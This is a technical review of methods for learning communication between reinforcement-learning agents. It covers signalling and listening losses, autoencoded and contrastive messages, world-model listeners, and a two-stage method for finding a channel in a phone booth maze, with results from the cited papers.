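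$$L_{\text{fit}}=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tau)\ln\bar\pi(a\mid\tau').$$

A second loss then pushes the listener's actual behaviour away from that average:

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid\tau)-\bar\pi(a\mid\tau')\right|.$$

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) restates both terms with the minus signs that the original pseudocode leaves out. Gradients from the first loss flow only through $\bar\pi$, and gradients from the second only through $\pi$. Otherwise, the listener could reduce the second loss by distorting how it behaves without messages.

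Suppose messages A and B arrive equally often, and the listener goes left 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Without messages, the best estimate is that it goes left half the time. After either message, the probability of each direction differs from that estimate by 0.4. These differences sum to 0.8, so the loss is −0.8. A listener that ignores messages has a loss of zero.

The formula comes from the causal influence score, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Eccles and colleagues replaced the divergence with absolute differences because training was more stable. The one-bit game suggests that absolute differences also help when the listener barely responds. The divergence in that game is about $2y^2$, so its gradient shrinks as $y$ approaches zero. The absolute difference is $2|y|$, and its gradient is the same size for weak responses as for strong ones.

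Zeros are safer here than in tests of trained agents, because the first loss trains the network on them throughout. When Eccles and colleagues set that loss's weight to zero in the digit-adding game, results got worse, but the other weights they tried all worked about equally well.

Each agent can compute its loss from its own network and experience, so the agents still train independently. The influence reward, by contrast, requires the listener's policy or a model of it.

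### Adding two digits

The digit-adding game tests whether the losses work when nothing else is difficult. The listener has a handwritten digit and must add it to another that only the speaker sees. Both agents earn 1 for the right sum, and without communication they can average at most 0.1.

Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs in each setting by REINFORCE and counted a run as successful if its final average reward exceeded 0.2.

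| Extra training signal | Successful runs | Average reward in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0% | – |
| Listener's loss | 88% | 0.92 |
| Speaker's loss | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both losses | 100% | 0.98 |

Eccles and colleagues tried entropy bonuses from 0 to 0.3 on both messages and actions, and no combination did better than agents without communication. So the entropy bonus alone doesn't explain the failures in the first row.

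To see how the losses helped, they measured how much each agent could gain from the channel at different points in training. Listener power is the reward of the best possible listener for the current speaker, minus the reward of the best listener without a channel. Speaker power is the reward of the best possible speaker for the current listener, minus the reward of a speaker that picks symbols at random. If the speaker has a perfect code, listener power is 0.9, even if the actual listener has not learned to read it.

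Without either loss, speaker power and listener power both stayed low throughout training. Adding the speaker's loss raised listener power first and then speaker power, while adding the listener's loss reversed that order. Each loss therefore made one agent worth learning from, and its partner then learned from ordinary reward, so the agents no longer had to change at the same time.

The speaker's loss worked slightly better than the listener's. This is plausible because a speaker that distinguishes digits is useful to any listener that learns its code, while a listener that merely reacts to symbols may give wrong answers after all of them. The speaker may then have little reason to prefer one symbol over another.

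### Finding more treasure

Treasure Hunt tests the same losses over 500 steps. Each episode has a new map, with the four shafts placed at random but at least three squares apart, so that an agent cannot see one shaft from another. Both agents start at random places in their corridors. Each agent has a recurrent network, learns by an actor-critic method, and keeps the same role in every episode. None of the pairs had an entropy bonus on messages.

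Eccles and colleagues again trained 50 pairs per setting. A run counts as successful if it earned more than 13, the best result of any pair without a channel.

| Extra losses | Successful runs (95% interval) | Reward in successful runs | Reward in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% (18–42%) | 14.67 | 12.45 |
| Listener's loss | 64% (50–76%) | 14.95 | 13.94 |
| Speaker's loss | 84% (71–92%) | 14.69 | 14.22 |
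| Both losses | 94% (84–98%) | 15.41 | 15.14 |

Agents trained with both losses collected about 22% more treasure overall than agents trained with neither. Most of the gain came from more pairs learning to use the channel. Among successful runs, reward rose only 5%, from 14.67 to 15.41.

By a rough calculation from the map, a collector that always knew where the treasure was could collect about 19 treasures per episode. It would usually have to climb 13 squares, walk about nine across and descend another 13, but one time in four the new treasure appears in the shaft where the collector already is, so the average is about 26 steps per treasure. The true limit is lower because the finder also needs time to look, but a reward of 15.14 still suggests that the agents' codes were incomplete.

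### A code for one shaft

Eccles and colleagues examined two pairs of agents trained with both losses, one with the median reward and one with the highest. In the median pair, the finder walked to the rightmost shaft and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether the treasure was there. The treasure was in that shaft about 75% of the time when the finder sent symbol 2, and less than 10% of the time when it sent symbol 1 or 3. The collector had to search the other three shafts without help.

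Even a perfect report on one shaft carries only 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four. The agents may have stopped there because any improvement requires several changes at once. The finder would have to leave its shaft to check others, which would make its existing reports less reliable, and the collector would have to learn what the new symbols meant. Eccles and colleagues call such codes local optima and say that the losses they propose "do not completely solve the joint exploration problem".

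The best pair used more of its symbols, but they still did not match shafts cleanly. When the pair used symbol 3, the treasure was in the leftmost shaft 56% of the time. Symbols 0 and 2 both indicated the right, with the treasure in the rightmost shaft 48% and 44% of the time, respectively.

The collectors' movements matched these meanings. In the median pair, the collector went right 32% of the time and left 3% after symbol 2. After symbol 1, it went right 5% of the time and left 26%. To check that the messages caused these movements, Eccles and colleagues took over the channel after 100 steps and continuously sent the symbol most strongly linked to a particular shaft. They then timed how long the collector took to get near the bottom of that shaft, stopping the timer just before it could see whether the treasure was there.

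| Pair | Normal messages | Constant symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100.6 steps | 36.1 steps |
| Best | 85.4 steps | 41.3 steps |

These averages over 100 episodes are good evidence of listening because they measure the message's effect over the whole trip, not just on the next action. A collector at the foot of another shaft needs more than 20 steps to climb out and descend again, so 36 steps leaves little time for searching elsewhere. Comparing the results with those for a second constant symbol would strengthen the test by checking whether any unchanging message makes the collector visit that shaft sooner.

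### What time and movement add

Without extra losses, agents succeeded more often in the long game (28%) than in the one-step game (0%), so a long episode does not always make communication less likely to emerge. This may be because the finder can repeat a symbol for hundreds of steps, giving the collector many chances to react. The two games also differ in their networks, learning algorithms and definitions of success, so their success rates are only roughly comparable.

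Treasure Hunt's extra difficulty shows up once the agents have help from the added losses. With the listener's loss, 88% of runs succeeded in the digit game but only 64% in Treasure Hunt. With the speaker's loss, the figures were 98% and 84%. In Treasure Hunt, the losses were also better at starting communication than at making it complete. With both losses, the median pair had a code for only one of four shafts, while successful pairs in the digit game averaged 0.98 out of 1.

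The listener's loss normally compares the listener's behaviour with what it would do if it had received no messages. Eccles and colleagues also tried a version that removed only the latest message. The two versions are identical in the digit game, which has only one message, and the loss worked in 88% of runs there. In a task with many messages, removing only the latest one brought no improvement, with or without the speaker's loss. This may be because the collector remembers earlier symbols, so removing the latest one changes little. The loss would then encourage the collector to react to each new symbol instead of retaining what it has already learned.

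*Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020) varied movement more directly. A speaker that saw the whole map guided a listener that saw only one square in each direction. A flag lay down one of two corridors, and the listener had time to explore only one. In the simplest version the listener just guessed the corridor, and even there the baseline agents found no useful code without a signalling loss. Unlike the loss in Treasure Hunt, this one encouraged messages from which a decoder could reconstruct the speaker's view. When the listener had to walk to the flag, agents could still do better than the 50% available without communication, but performance dropped sharply when the flag was further away. This is modest evidence, with as few as three runs per setting, but it is consistent with the Treasure Hunt results.

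### Why the influence reward did not help

Eccles and colleagues also tested the influence reward used in Cleanup and Harvest. In the digit game, it never led to communication in 50 runs, although they tried weights from 0.01 to 10. In Treasure Hunt, with weights from 0.01 to 1, it did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

Their explanation for the digit game, which matches what the one-bit game suggests, is that the most influential message for a given listener has nothing to do with the digit the speaker sees. If symbol 7 changes the listener's answer most, the speaker has the most influence by sending 7 for every digit. The speaker's loss adds the missing connection between symbols and digits.

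Jaques and colleagues had argued that influential messages must be useful, since a listener can ignore useless ones. This argument applies only once the speaker has some influence, and in the digit game the speaker never seemed to gain any. In Cleanup and Harvest, using shared layers for moves and messages may have given messages some initial meaning. The Treasure Hunt networks also shared layers this way, but that was not enough to get the agents started.

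These results show that the influence reward doesn't always get agents to use a channel they have been ignoring. They don't contradict the gains in Cleanup and Harvest, where the games, rewards and training differed. Jaques and colleagues also raised the weight of the influence reward gradually in some of their experiments, which Eccles and colleagues don't report trying.

### Stronger baselines, more agents and more symbols

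The comparison in Treasure Hunt exists partly because reviewers asked for it. One of the three NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of the paper by Eccles and colleagues thought the two methods were so similar that they should be tested against each other. The meta-reviewer then urged Eccles and colleagues to add the result whether or not it favoured their own method.

Another objection was that the baselines were too weak. A reviewer suggested starting with fewer digits and adding more as the agents improved, which might have helped ordinary agents find a code. Eccles and colleagues tuned the entropy bonuses for these agents in the digit game but report no such curriculum. In Treasure Hunt, they used agents without a channel to choose the network sizes and the entropy bonus for actions, then kept these settings fixed. They also tuned the loss weight for agents with one of the extra losses, but did no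 further tuning for ordinary communicating agents. The gap between 28% and 94% may therefore somewhat overstate the advantage of the extra losses, though pairs with both losses reused the settings found for each loss separately, without further tuning.

The same reviewer doubted that the listener's loss would remain useful in harder tasks. A good listener may have no reason to change its behaviour after a message, and a change in behaviour doesn't prove that it understood. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky similarly criticise losses that reward short-term reactions. They say these losses can turn messages into mere commands, whereas people take in a lot of information without acting on it straight away. The version that removes all earlier messages partly addresses this criticism, because it also counts reactions to old messages. But it still favours a listener whose every action depends on something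 it was told, even when no message is relevant to that action.

A third concern was scale. Both games had two agents and at most 20 symbols, and one reviewer wanted tests with more of both. More symbols allow a richer code but give the speaker more to try out. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, for instance, limited its agents to one-bit messages to make learning easier. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the speaker's loss to messages made of real numbers, but tests it only in two small games. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) tests the two losses together, using longer messages and up to three agents. Average reward rose from 0.17 to 0.73 in a task where two doors had to be opened in the right order, but the gains in two other tasks were small. The paper also reports that the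 losses need a lot of tuning for each task.

There is also little theory to predict when the losses will help. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists their justification as an open question. Eccles and colleagues tested only cooperative games. They warn that when agents' interests conflict, an agent trained to reveal information or respond to messages could be easier to exploit.

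Lo and colleagues tested the listener's loss with four predators that could not see each other and had to surround two prey on a 7-by-7 grid. They left out the speaker's loss because the agents' messages were continuous. Agents with the listener's loss caught both prey in 50% of the final test episodes, against 48% for agents without a communication channel, but they more often caught no prey at all (50% of episodes against 37%). With only six training runs per method, these differences could be due to chance, but they do not suggest that the listener's loss alone helps in a larger team.

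## Sending compressed observations in the two-door task

The extra losses in Treasure Hunt encourage a speaker to use its symbols, but the speaker still has to learn a better code from reward. Lin and colleagues removed reward from the speaker's training. Each of their agents learns to compress its view into a short string of symbols from which it can rebuild that view, and broadcasts the string at every step. The agents use reward only to learn how to move and listen.

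### From a view to ten bits

The compression uses an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and tries to reproduce it at the other end. On each step:

1. An image encoder turns the pixels of the agent's view into a vector of features, $\phi$.
2. A smaller network reduces $\phi$ to ten numbers.
3. Quantisation rounds each number to one of two values. The message is therefore a string of ten bits, with 1,024 possibilities.
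4. A decoder turns the ten bits into $\hat\phi$, its reconstruction of the features.
5. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, $\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2$.

Rounding blocks the gradient in step 3, because a tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same. Suppose the smaller network outputs 0.7, which rounds to 1, and the decoder would make a smaller error if it received slightly less than 1. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient back as if there were no rounding, so the update lowers the 0.7. After enough such updates, the output falls below 0.5 and the bit flips to 0. The gradient runs from each agent's decoder to its own encoder, so no gradients pass between agents and they can train independently.

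The other agents receive the ten bits on the next step. Each listener combines all incoming messages with the features of its own view, and a recurrent network chooses a move. An actor-critic method trains this part on reward.

In the one-bit game, a speaker trained this way can rebuild the bit only if it sends different symbols for 0 and 1. Training therefore moves $x$ to $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ whatever the listener does, and the listener's gradient, $2x$, reaches its maximum size. Training also no longer gets stuck when the bit is biased, because the speaker can learn to rebuild the bit with more than 70% accuracy without any training signal from the listener.

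Sending compressed observations removes the speaker's half of the joint exploration problem. The speaker no longer has to detect the effect of a symbol on a late and noisy reward, but the listener still does. The listener also has to learn a separate code for each partner, since nothing makes the agents use the same one, and the codes keep changing until the autoencoders converge. Lin and colleagues found that task performance improved sharply only once the reconstruction loss was low.

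### Doors, a goal and photographs

In RedBlueDoors, two agents start at random places on a 10-by-10 grid with a red door and a blue door on opposite sides. Each agent sees only the 3-by-3 block around it. Both earn a reward of 1 if they open the red door and then the blue one. If they open the blue door first, the episode ends with no reward. An episode can last up to 2,048 steps. The most useful message an agent can send is that the red door is open.

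FindGoal puts three agents on a 15-by-15 grid with 25 obstacles, and each sees a 7-by-7 block. Each agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and another 1 if all three reach it within 512 steps. The third task is the five-step digit game with photographs from ten classes instead of digits, so random guessing also averages 0.1 here.

The table gives averages over ten runs. In FindGoal every method eventually gets all three agents to the goal, so the measure is how long this takes.

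| What the agents send | RedBlueDoors: reward | Image game: reward | FindGoal: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.08 | 169 |
| Symbols learned from reward | 0.17 | 0.10 | 185 |
| The same, with signalling and listening losses | 0.73 | 0.14 | 158 |
| The policy network's hidden numbers, cut to fit the channel (two versions) | 0.71 and 0.74 | 0.13 and 0.09 | 160 and 229 |
| The policy network's full hidden vector | 0.91 | 0.35 | 111 |
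| Autoencoded observations | 0.98 | 0.35 | 104 |

Agents without a channel scored 0.12, but they could have scored 1 in the two-door task if one agent had opened both doors in order while the other kept away. Even agents that opened every door they came across would open the red one first about half the time, and would score near 0.5 if they found the other door in time. The silent agents had failed to learn even simple policies, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.98 overstates how much information the task requires agents to exchange.

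There is better evidence that the agents listened. Over 256 test episodes, Lin and colleagues tracked the action entropy of whichever agent opened the blue door. It dropped sharply when the red door opened, but not for agents trained without autoencoding. The doors are on opposite sides and each agent has a 3-by-3 view, so an agent near the blue door cannot see the red one. The drop therefore suggests that the agent was responding to messages, except in any episodes where it opened both doors itself.

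Sending the cut-down hidden numbers worked about as well in RedBlueDoors as sending symbols trained with the signalling and listening losses. Like CommNet's messages, these numbers depend on the speaker's situation from the start, and that alone seems to explain much of the gain in this task. They did not help in the other two tasks.

Agents did worst on the shortest task, where their reward of 0.35 means they named about a third of the pictures correctly. They could send ten bits, far more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten classes. Sending the full hidden vector did no better, so the channel was probably not the bottleneck. The agents had to learn from reward how to recognise photographs, which is hard even without a partner.

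### Training the speaker on reward as well

Adding reward to the speaker's training did not improve performance, even though an autoencoder's own training takes no account of the task. Lin and colleagues placed a second network on top of the autoencoded representation and trained it by reinforcement learning to choose what to send. Performance got worse in RedBlueDoors and the image game and stayed about the same in FindGoal. Training for up to a million iterations did not help, nor did alternating between the two objectives.

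They suggest that the rewards for messages are too weakly connected to what the speaker sees, and that the conflicting updates add noise. The one-bit game suggests a simpler reason. A new network that starts by choosing symbols at random hides the autoencoder's code from the listener, which returns $x$ to near zero and brings back the joint exploration problem. These agents trained the same autoencoder, so better image features alone probably do not explain the success of autoencoded messages in the table.

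Later results are mixed. Lo and colleagues added DIAL's gradients to autoencoded messages and found that agents generally did worse, except in FindGoal, where they did about the same. *SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) reports a small improvement in FindGoal, from about 215 steps to 200. In Treasure Hunt, speakers that learned from both reward and a signalling loss did much better than speakers that learned from reward alone. Training on reward does not always make a speaker's code worse, but it seems to do more harm when the code has to pass through a separate, untrained policy before it reaches the listener.

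### Saying everything, and only about now

Autoencoding agents describe their view whether or not anyone needs it, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when agents have to be selective about what they send. The reconstruction loss also favours the features that vary most. Suppose a view has two features, one equal to 2 or −2 and the other to 1 or −1, and the message has a single bit. Sending the sign of the first feature leaves a squared error of 1, compared with 4 for the second, so the speaker will report the first even if only the second matters to the task. Ten bits are probably enough for a few grid squares, but a crowded scene would force this kind of choice.

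A message also describes only what the agent currently sees. An agent that opens the red door and walks away can no longer report the open door, so its partner has to remember the earlier message. In Treasure Hunt, a finder that left a shaft would stop reporting what it had seen there.

Lin and colleagues name two further limitations. All their agents have the same architecture and autoencoding loss, though each trains its own copy. All three tasks are also cooperative, so the experiments don't test what happens when an agent would help a rival by honestly describing what it sees.

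### A listener that predicts what it will see

The listeners above learn what messages mean from reward alone. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky gave theirs another source of information, its own later observations. In their forked-path game, where a speaker knows which corridor holds a flag, the listener has a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe. It works as follows:

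1. The listener compresses its current view into a code, $z_t$.
2. When a message $m_t$ arrives, the network combines it with $z_t$ to form a belief, $\beta$. Training adjusts this belief to predict the codes of everything the listener sees afterwards, $P(z_{t+1},\dots,z_T\mid m_t,z_t)$.
3. The belief stays the same until another message arrives.
4. The policy chooses a move from $z_t$ and $\beta$.

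Suppose the speaker tends to send symbol 1 when the flag is on the left. When the listener receives 1 and goes left, it usually sees a flag there, so its belief after receiving 1 gradually comes to include a flag on the left. The listener can learn this from its prediction errors, without tracing a reward back to the message. Keeping the belief in memory also preserves the information until the listener needs it for a decision. But if the speaker sends noise, the listener can't use the messages to predict anything, so the speaker needed its own reconstruction loss.

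The method depends on strong assumptions. The speaker must send information that matters for the reward, the listener must encounter what the message describes often enough to connect the two, and objects must stay fixed. RedBlueDoors would violate the last assumption because a door opens partway through the episode.

The experiments support the world model only modestly. In the shorter walking game, listeners did about equally well with and without it. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky say that it helps most on longer paths, where success was much lower overall. Its more distinctive benefit is that a decoder can turn the listener's belief back into a picture, so researchers can see directly how the listener interprets a message. After one symbol, for example, the picture showed a flag in the right-hand corridor. The game is too simple to show whether the symbol means "the flag is on the right"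 or just "go right", since both lead to the same behaviour.

### Matching messages between agents

An autoencoding speaker ignores how its partners describe the same world. Lo and Sengupta (2022), in *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, start from the idea that agents in one episode see different parts of the same state, so their messages should resemble each other more than they resemble messages from other episodes. Contrastive learning trains a network on this kind of comparison by making its representations of matching items more similar to each other than to those of other items.

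Each message is a vector of four numbers, which the loss rescales to length 1. For a message $m$, let $H$ be the set of messages that should match it and $K$ the set of all other messages in the batch. The loss is

$$L(m)=-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\ln\frac{e^{m\cdot h/\eta}}{\sum_{k\in K}e^{m\cdot k/\eta}},$$

with $\eta=0.1$. Suppose there is one matching message, whose product with $m$ is 0.9, and one from another episode, whose product is 0.5. The fraction is then $e^9/(e^9+e^5)=0.982$ and the loss is 0.02. If the two products were the other way round, the loss would be 4.02. Each agent calculates the loss from messages it has sent and received, so it needs no decoder and no access to its partners' networks.

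In the 2022 version, every message from the same episode counted as a match. This suits facts that never change, such as a goal's position, but it also makes messages sent before and after a door opens more alike. In their later paper, Lo and colleagues counted only messages within five steps of each other. The size of this window affected performance, and agents trained without a window did poorly in the pursuit game with four predators and two prey.

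Contrastive agents with the five-step window caught both prey in 67% of 60 final test episodes, compared with 52% for agents with autoencoded messages, 48% for agents without a channel and 33% for agents trained with DIAL. Agents with autoencoded messages succeeded in only two more episodes than agents without a channel, a much weaker result than in RedBlueDoors. The contrastive agents' lead is larger, but the results come from six training runs and vary a lot.

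The contrastive method had its clearest advantage in a harder version of FindGoal, where agents saw only a 3-by-3 block. Lo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a message which of five regions of the map held the goal. The classifier was right 91% of the time with contrastive messages and 76% with autoencoded ones. An agent's view shows where the goal is relative to that agent, and an autoencoder isn't trained to convert this into a position on the map. The contrastive method matches messages from agents in different places, which favours facts that are true for all of them, such as the goal's position on the map.

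The loss also leads teammates to use similar codes. Lo and colleagues fed the same observations to different agents in FindGoal and measured the similarity of their messages, where 1 means that the messages point in the same direction. The average was 0.92 with the contrastive loss, 0.85 with autoencoding and 0.50 with DIAL. However, only agents trained together share a code. Contrastive agents from separate training runs needed about 469 of the 512 steps when put together.

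Abouelyazid and Hammad add several losses to this one, including one that links a message to the agent's later states and one that groups messages around a small set of typical examples. Their method finished FindGoal in about 120 steps, compared with 175 for the earlier contrastive method and 140 when that method also used DIAL's gradients. It took 77% longer to run than simpler self-supervised methods. But the paper states that its agents do not explicitly pass messages to one another when they act. The losses may therefore have shortened episodes by improving the agents' internal representations, so the result is not good evidence about communication.

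### Messages drawn from memory

If a speaker learns its code without reward, it should be able to inform others even when it gains nothing itself. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) tested this in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a task called Observer. One agent sees which square of a 4-by-4 grid hides a reward but can never earn a reward itself. The other moves around the grid and has to dig in the right square. Each agent learns to rebuild its own observation from all the agents' messages combined, with a penalty that keeps its choice of symbols close to uniform. Without the penalty, and with a decoder that uses only the agent's own message, this is the method of Lin and colleagues.

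The digging agent did significantly better when the observer sent compressed observations than when messages were learned from reward, since the reward gave the observer no reason to inform the digging agent. Replacing the trained messages with random ones lowered performance, so the digging agent was using their content. The observer still described only its current view.

Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026), in *Dreamer-CPC*, instead drew messages from a world model's memory, which summarises what the agent has seen and done. They used Observer with 200-step episodes and a new 500-step task, CatchApple. In CatchApple, one agent watches objects fall, sometimes diagonally, through a grid with one hidden row. The other must stand in the right column before each object lands, but sees the object's column only when it is too late to move. Again only the second agent earns rewards, and the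 table gives its typical return over ten runs.

| Agents | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| World model, observations shared directly | 53.6 | 38.2 |
| World model, four symbols with 5 options each | 39.9 | 28.5 |
| World model, one symbol with 20 options | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Messages from the current view (better of the same two channels) | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| World model, no messages | 0.5 | 5.9 |

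A world model without messages earned little reward in either task, so the gains depend on communication. In CatchApple, messages about the current view worked no better than no messages. It is less clear whether the speaker's memory made the difference, because the agents that described their current view used a different learning algorithm, and in Yoshida and Taniguchi's original version their policy networks had no memory. A listener with memory might work out an object's path from a series of such descriptions. The world-model agents that shared their observations directly earned the most reward, which suggests that such a listener can manage without the speaker's memory. Takayama and colleagues did not test world-model agents whose learned messages described only the current view, which would have shown how much the speaker's memory adds when the channel is narrow.

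One symbol, chosen from twenty, is enough to name any of Observer's 16 squares, yet agents that sent one symbol earned only half as much as those that sent four. The extra symbols may have made a useful code easier to find, but this is a guess, because Takayama and colleagues did not analyse what the messages meant.

Agents that learn with world models can still depend on each other during training, even when they pass no gradients between them. In *Dreamer-CPC*, agents practise on imagined episodes in which they exchange messages at every step, so each agent needs its partners to run their own models alongside it. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the policy to imitate expert demonstrations. Its two agents jointly steered a point around a star-shaped curve for 200 steps. Exchanging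 messages helped consistently only when each agent could see just one of the point's two coordinates. Because the demonstrations already showed the agents how to act, the experiment does not address the difficulty of learning to move and listen from reward.

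## Finding the channel in the phone booth maze

In most of the tasks so far, agents could send a message on any step, but real channels are often more restricted. Laser links between satellites, for example, work only with a clear line of sight. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained agents that had to find a working channel before they could learn a code for it.

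### Two rooms and two exits

The speaker and the listener start in separate rooms. The listener's room has two exits, and only the speaker knows which is the right one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener leaves by the right exit and −0.5 if it leaves by the wrong one. On each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stand still, or give one of two hints, "up" or "down". A hint reaches the listener only if both agents are standing in working phone booths.

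In the main version, the speaker's room is twice as long as the listener's and contains one working booth and two identical-looking decoys. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. Each agent sees only its own room, so the speaker can't tell whether the listener is at the other end of the line.

A listener that guesses earns $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25$ on average. To see what the booths add to the difficulty, suppose that the speaker's hint matches the right exit with probability $\tfrac12+x$, the listener follows it with probability $\tfrac12+y$, and a hint gets through in a fraction $c$ of episodes. In the remaining episodes the listener guesses. The expected reward is then

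$$0.25+3cxy.$$

With an always-open channel, $c=1$ and this is the one-bit game again. In the maze the agents also have to raise $c$ by visiting the booths, but the reward for doing so is $3xy$, which is zero until they share a code that gives the hints meaning. The gradients for $x$ and $y$ are $3cy$ and $3cx$, so the agents can't develop that code while $c$ is near zero.

The maze also makes credit assignment harder. If a listener follows hints 55% of the time and every hint gets through, the right hint earns the speaker 0.15 more than the wrong one. By the rule of thumb used for the one-bit game, the speaker needs about 25 episodes to detect the difference. If each agent is in its booth only a fifth of the time, the listener misses most hints, so the gap shrinks to 0.03 and the speaker must give 625 hints to detect it. The speaker can give a hint in only one episode out of five, so this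 takes about 3,100 episodes.

The listener may not wait that long. With a discount factor of 0.99, an immediate guess is worth slightly more than a later one, so a listener that no longer relies on hints does best by leaving at once.

### Rewarding places where a hint gets through

Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues split the problem into two stages. In the first, the agents learn to reach a working channel. The algorithm adds a bonus to the task reward $R$ wherever the speaker's action $A^1$ can change the listener's next observation $O^2$:

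$$R'=R+\beta\,I(A^1;O^2).$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero almost everywhere, because nothing the speaker does in its own room affects what the listener sees. It is positive only when both agents are in working booths. The algorithm calculates it by trying all the speaker's actions in a simulator. If the algorithm weights the seven actions equally and the listener has not yet received a hint, $I$ is 0.80 nats. With $\beta=2$, the setting in the experiments, each step in the booths would then earn about 1.6, which is more than the reward for taking the right exit.

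This bonus gives the agents a reason to raise $c$ even when $x$ and $y$ are zero. They still have to explore jointly to arrive at the booths together, but they no longer need a code for the visit to be rewarded. The bonus also differs from the influence reward, which depends on how the listener's action changes. A hint that the listener ignores earns no influence reward, even though it changes what the listener observes.

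Because the simulator tries every action, the bonus is the same whether the speaker gives a hint or stands still. It brings the agents to the booths but doesn't encourage them to use the phone. A separate term in the loss does that:

$$L=L_{\text{OBL}}-\kappa\,I(A^1;O^2;\pi_\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{OBL}}$ is the loss of the underlying learning algorithm, off-belief learning, and the mutual information now depends on how often the speaker's policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses each action. For a speaker in a working booth, it takes these values:

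| What the speaker does | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Always gives the same hint | 0 |
| Gives each hint half the time | 0.69 |
| Chooses all seven actions equally often | 0.80 |
| Gives each hint a third of the time and no hint otherwise | 1.10 |

The last policy scores highest because giving no hint works as a third signal. Under this policy, each hint is five times as likely as each of the other five actions, if those five are equally likely. The trained speaker did prefer the two hints to its other actions, and chose those two about equally often.

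The loss could not replace the bonus. Outside the booths, the mutual information is zero for every policy, so the loss gives the agents no signal about which way to walk.

The researchers also tried a flat bonus for standing in the booths. Agents trained with it found the channel, but they learned to prefer any action that kept them in the booths, including some that communicated nothing.

### Keeping the hints meaningless for now

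During the first stage, the agents should not decide which hint stands for which exit, because a code that forms early changes the rewards they receive while they are still searching. Off-belief learning prevents a code from forming this early. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Off-Belief Learning* for agents that must work with partners they have never met, and explained it with a small game.

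Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn on a light bulb that Bob sees, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet (a reward of −5), or end the game for a reward of 1. The pair gets 10 if Bob guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gets 0.5 if he declines to guess.

Agents that train together in the ordinary way learn to use the bulb and earn 10. But some pairs use "on" to mean a cat, and others use it to mean a dog. When Hu and colleagues paired an Alice and a Bob from different training runs, the new pair earned 10 in about half the cases and lost 10 in the rest.

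An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while assuming that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $h$ is what the agent itself has seen and done, and $g$ is a full history of the game that fits it, the value the agent learns is

$$V(h)=\sum_g P(g\mid h,\pi_0)\,V_{\pi_1}(g).$$

The first factor is the probability of $g$ if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far, and the second is the expected return after $g$ if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from then on. At the first level, $\pi_0$ is random. A random Alice would turn on the bulb equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the bulb and declines to guess. Using the bulb therefore earns 0.5. Removing the barrier earns $10-5=5$, because Bob can then see the pet regardless of why Alice removed it. Every training run finds this solution, so an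 Alice from one run can play with a Bob from any other.

Hu and colleagues prove that with a fixed $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, the method has only one solution. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own, first-level agents scored 20.92 out of 25 when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from other runs. Higher levels gradually bring conventions back. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) explains that each level interprets past actions using the policy of the level below.

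Incompatible codes also arise in longer tasks. When Chauhan and Bera paired aerial observers with ground vehicles from different training runs, success fell from 98% to 14%. The best translation they could construct between the codes left at least 77% of that gap.

In the phone booth maze, first-level off-belief learning keeps the speaker indifferent between the two hints. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect that agents trained this way would also adapt faster if a booth reversed every hint, but they did not test this.

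### Learning the code

The second stage uses independent Q-learning instead of off-belief learning, and DIAL passes the listener's error back through the hint to the speaker. DIAL needs whole episodes, but a hint gets through in only some of them. The algorithm therefore stores those episodes in a separate memory and passes gradients only at the steps when the line was open.

The researchers ran each method with four random seeds. In the first stage, their agents quickly learned to reach the working booth in the fewest possible steps. None of the comparison methods found the booth within the 20-step limit. These were independent Q-learning, off-belief learning without the bonus, the influence reward, and two centralised methods, QMIX and an actor-critic method with a shared value estimate.

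Agents trained with any of the five comparison methods also ended up guessing in the full task, with an average reward of about 0.25. The two-stage agents earned significantly more. Their listener waited in its booth for a hint and then walked to the exit the hint indicated. The centralised methods evaluated the agents' choices using full information, which helps little if the agents never try the choices that matter.

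The two-stage agents received a bonus that led them to the booth and the other methods did not, so the comparison doesn't show that mutual information is the best way to find it. A fairer test would have let the agents with the flat bonus continue to the second stage with DIAL, since they also found the channel.

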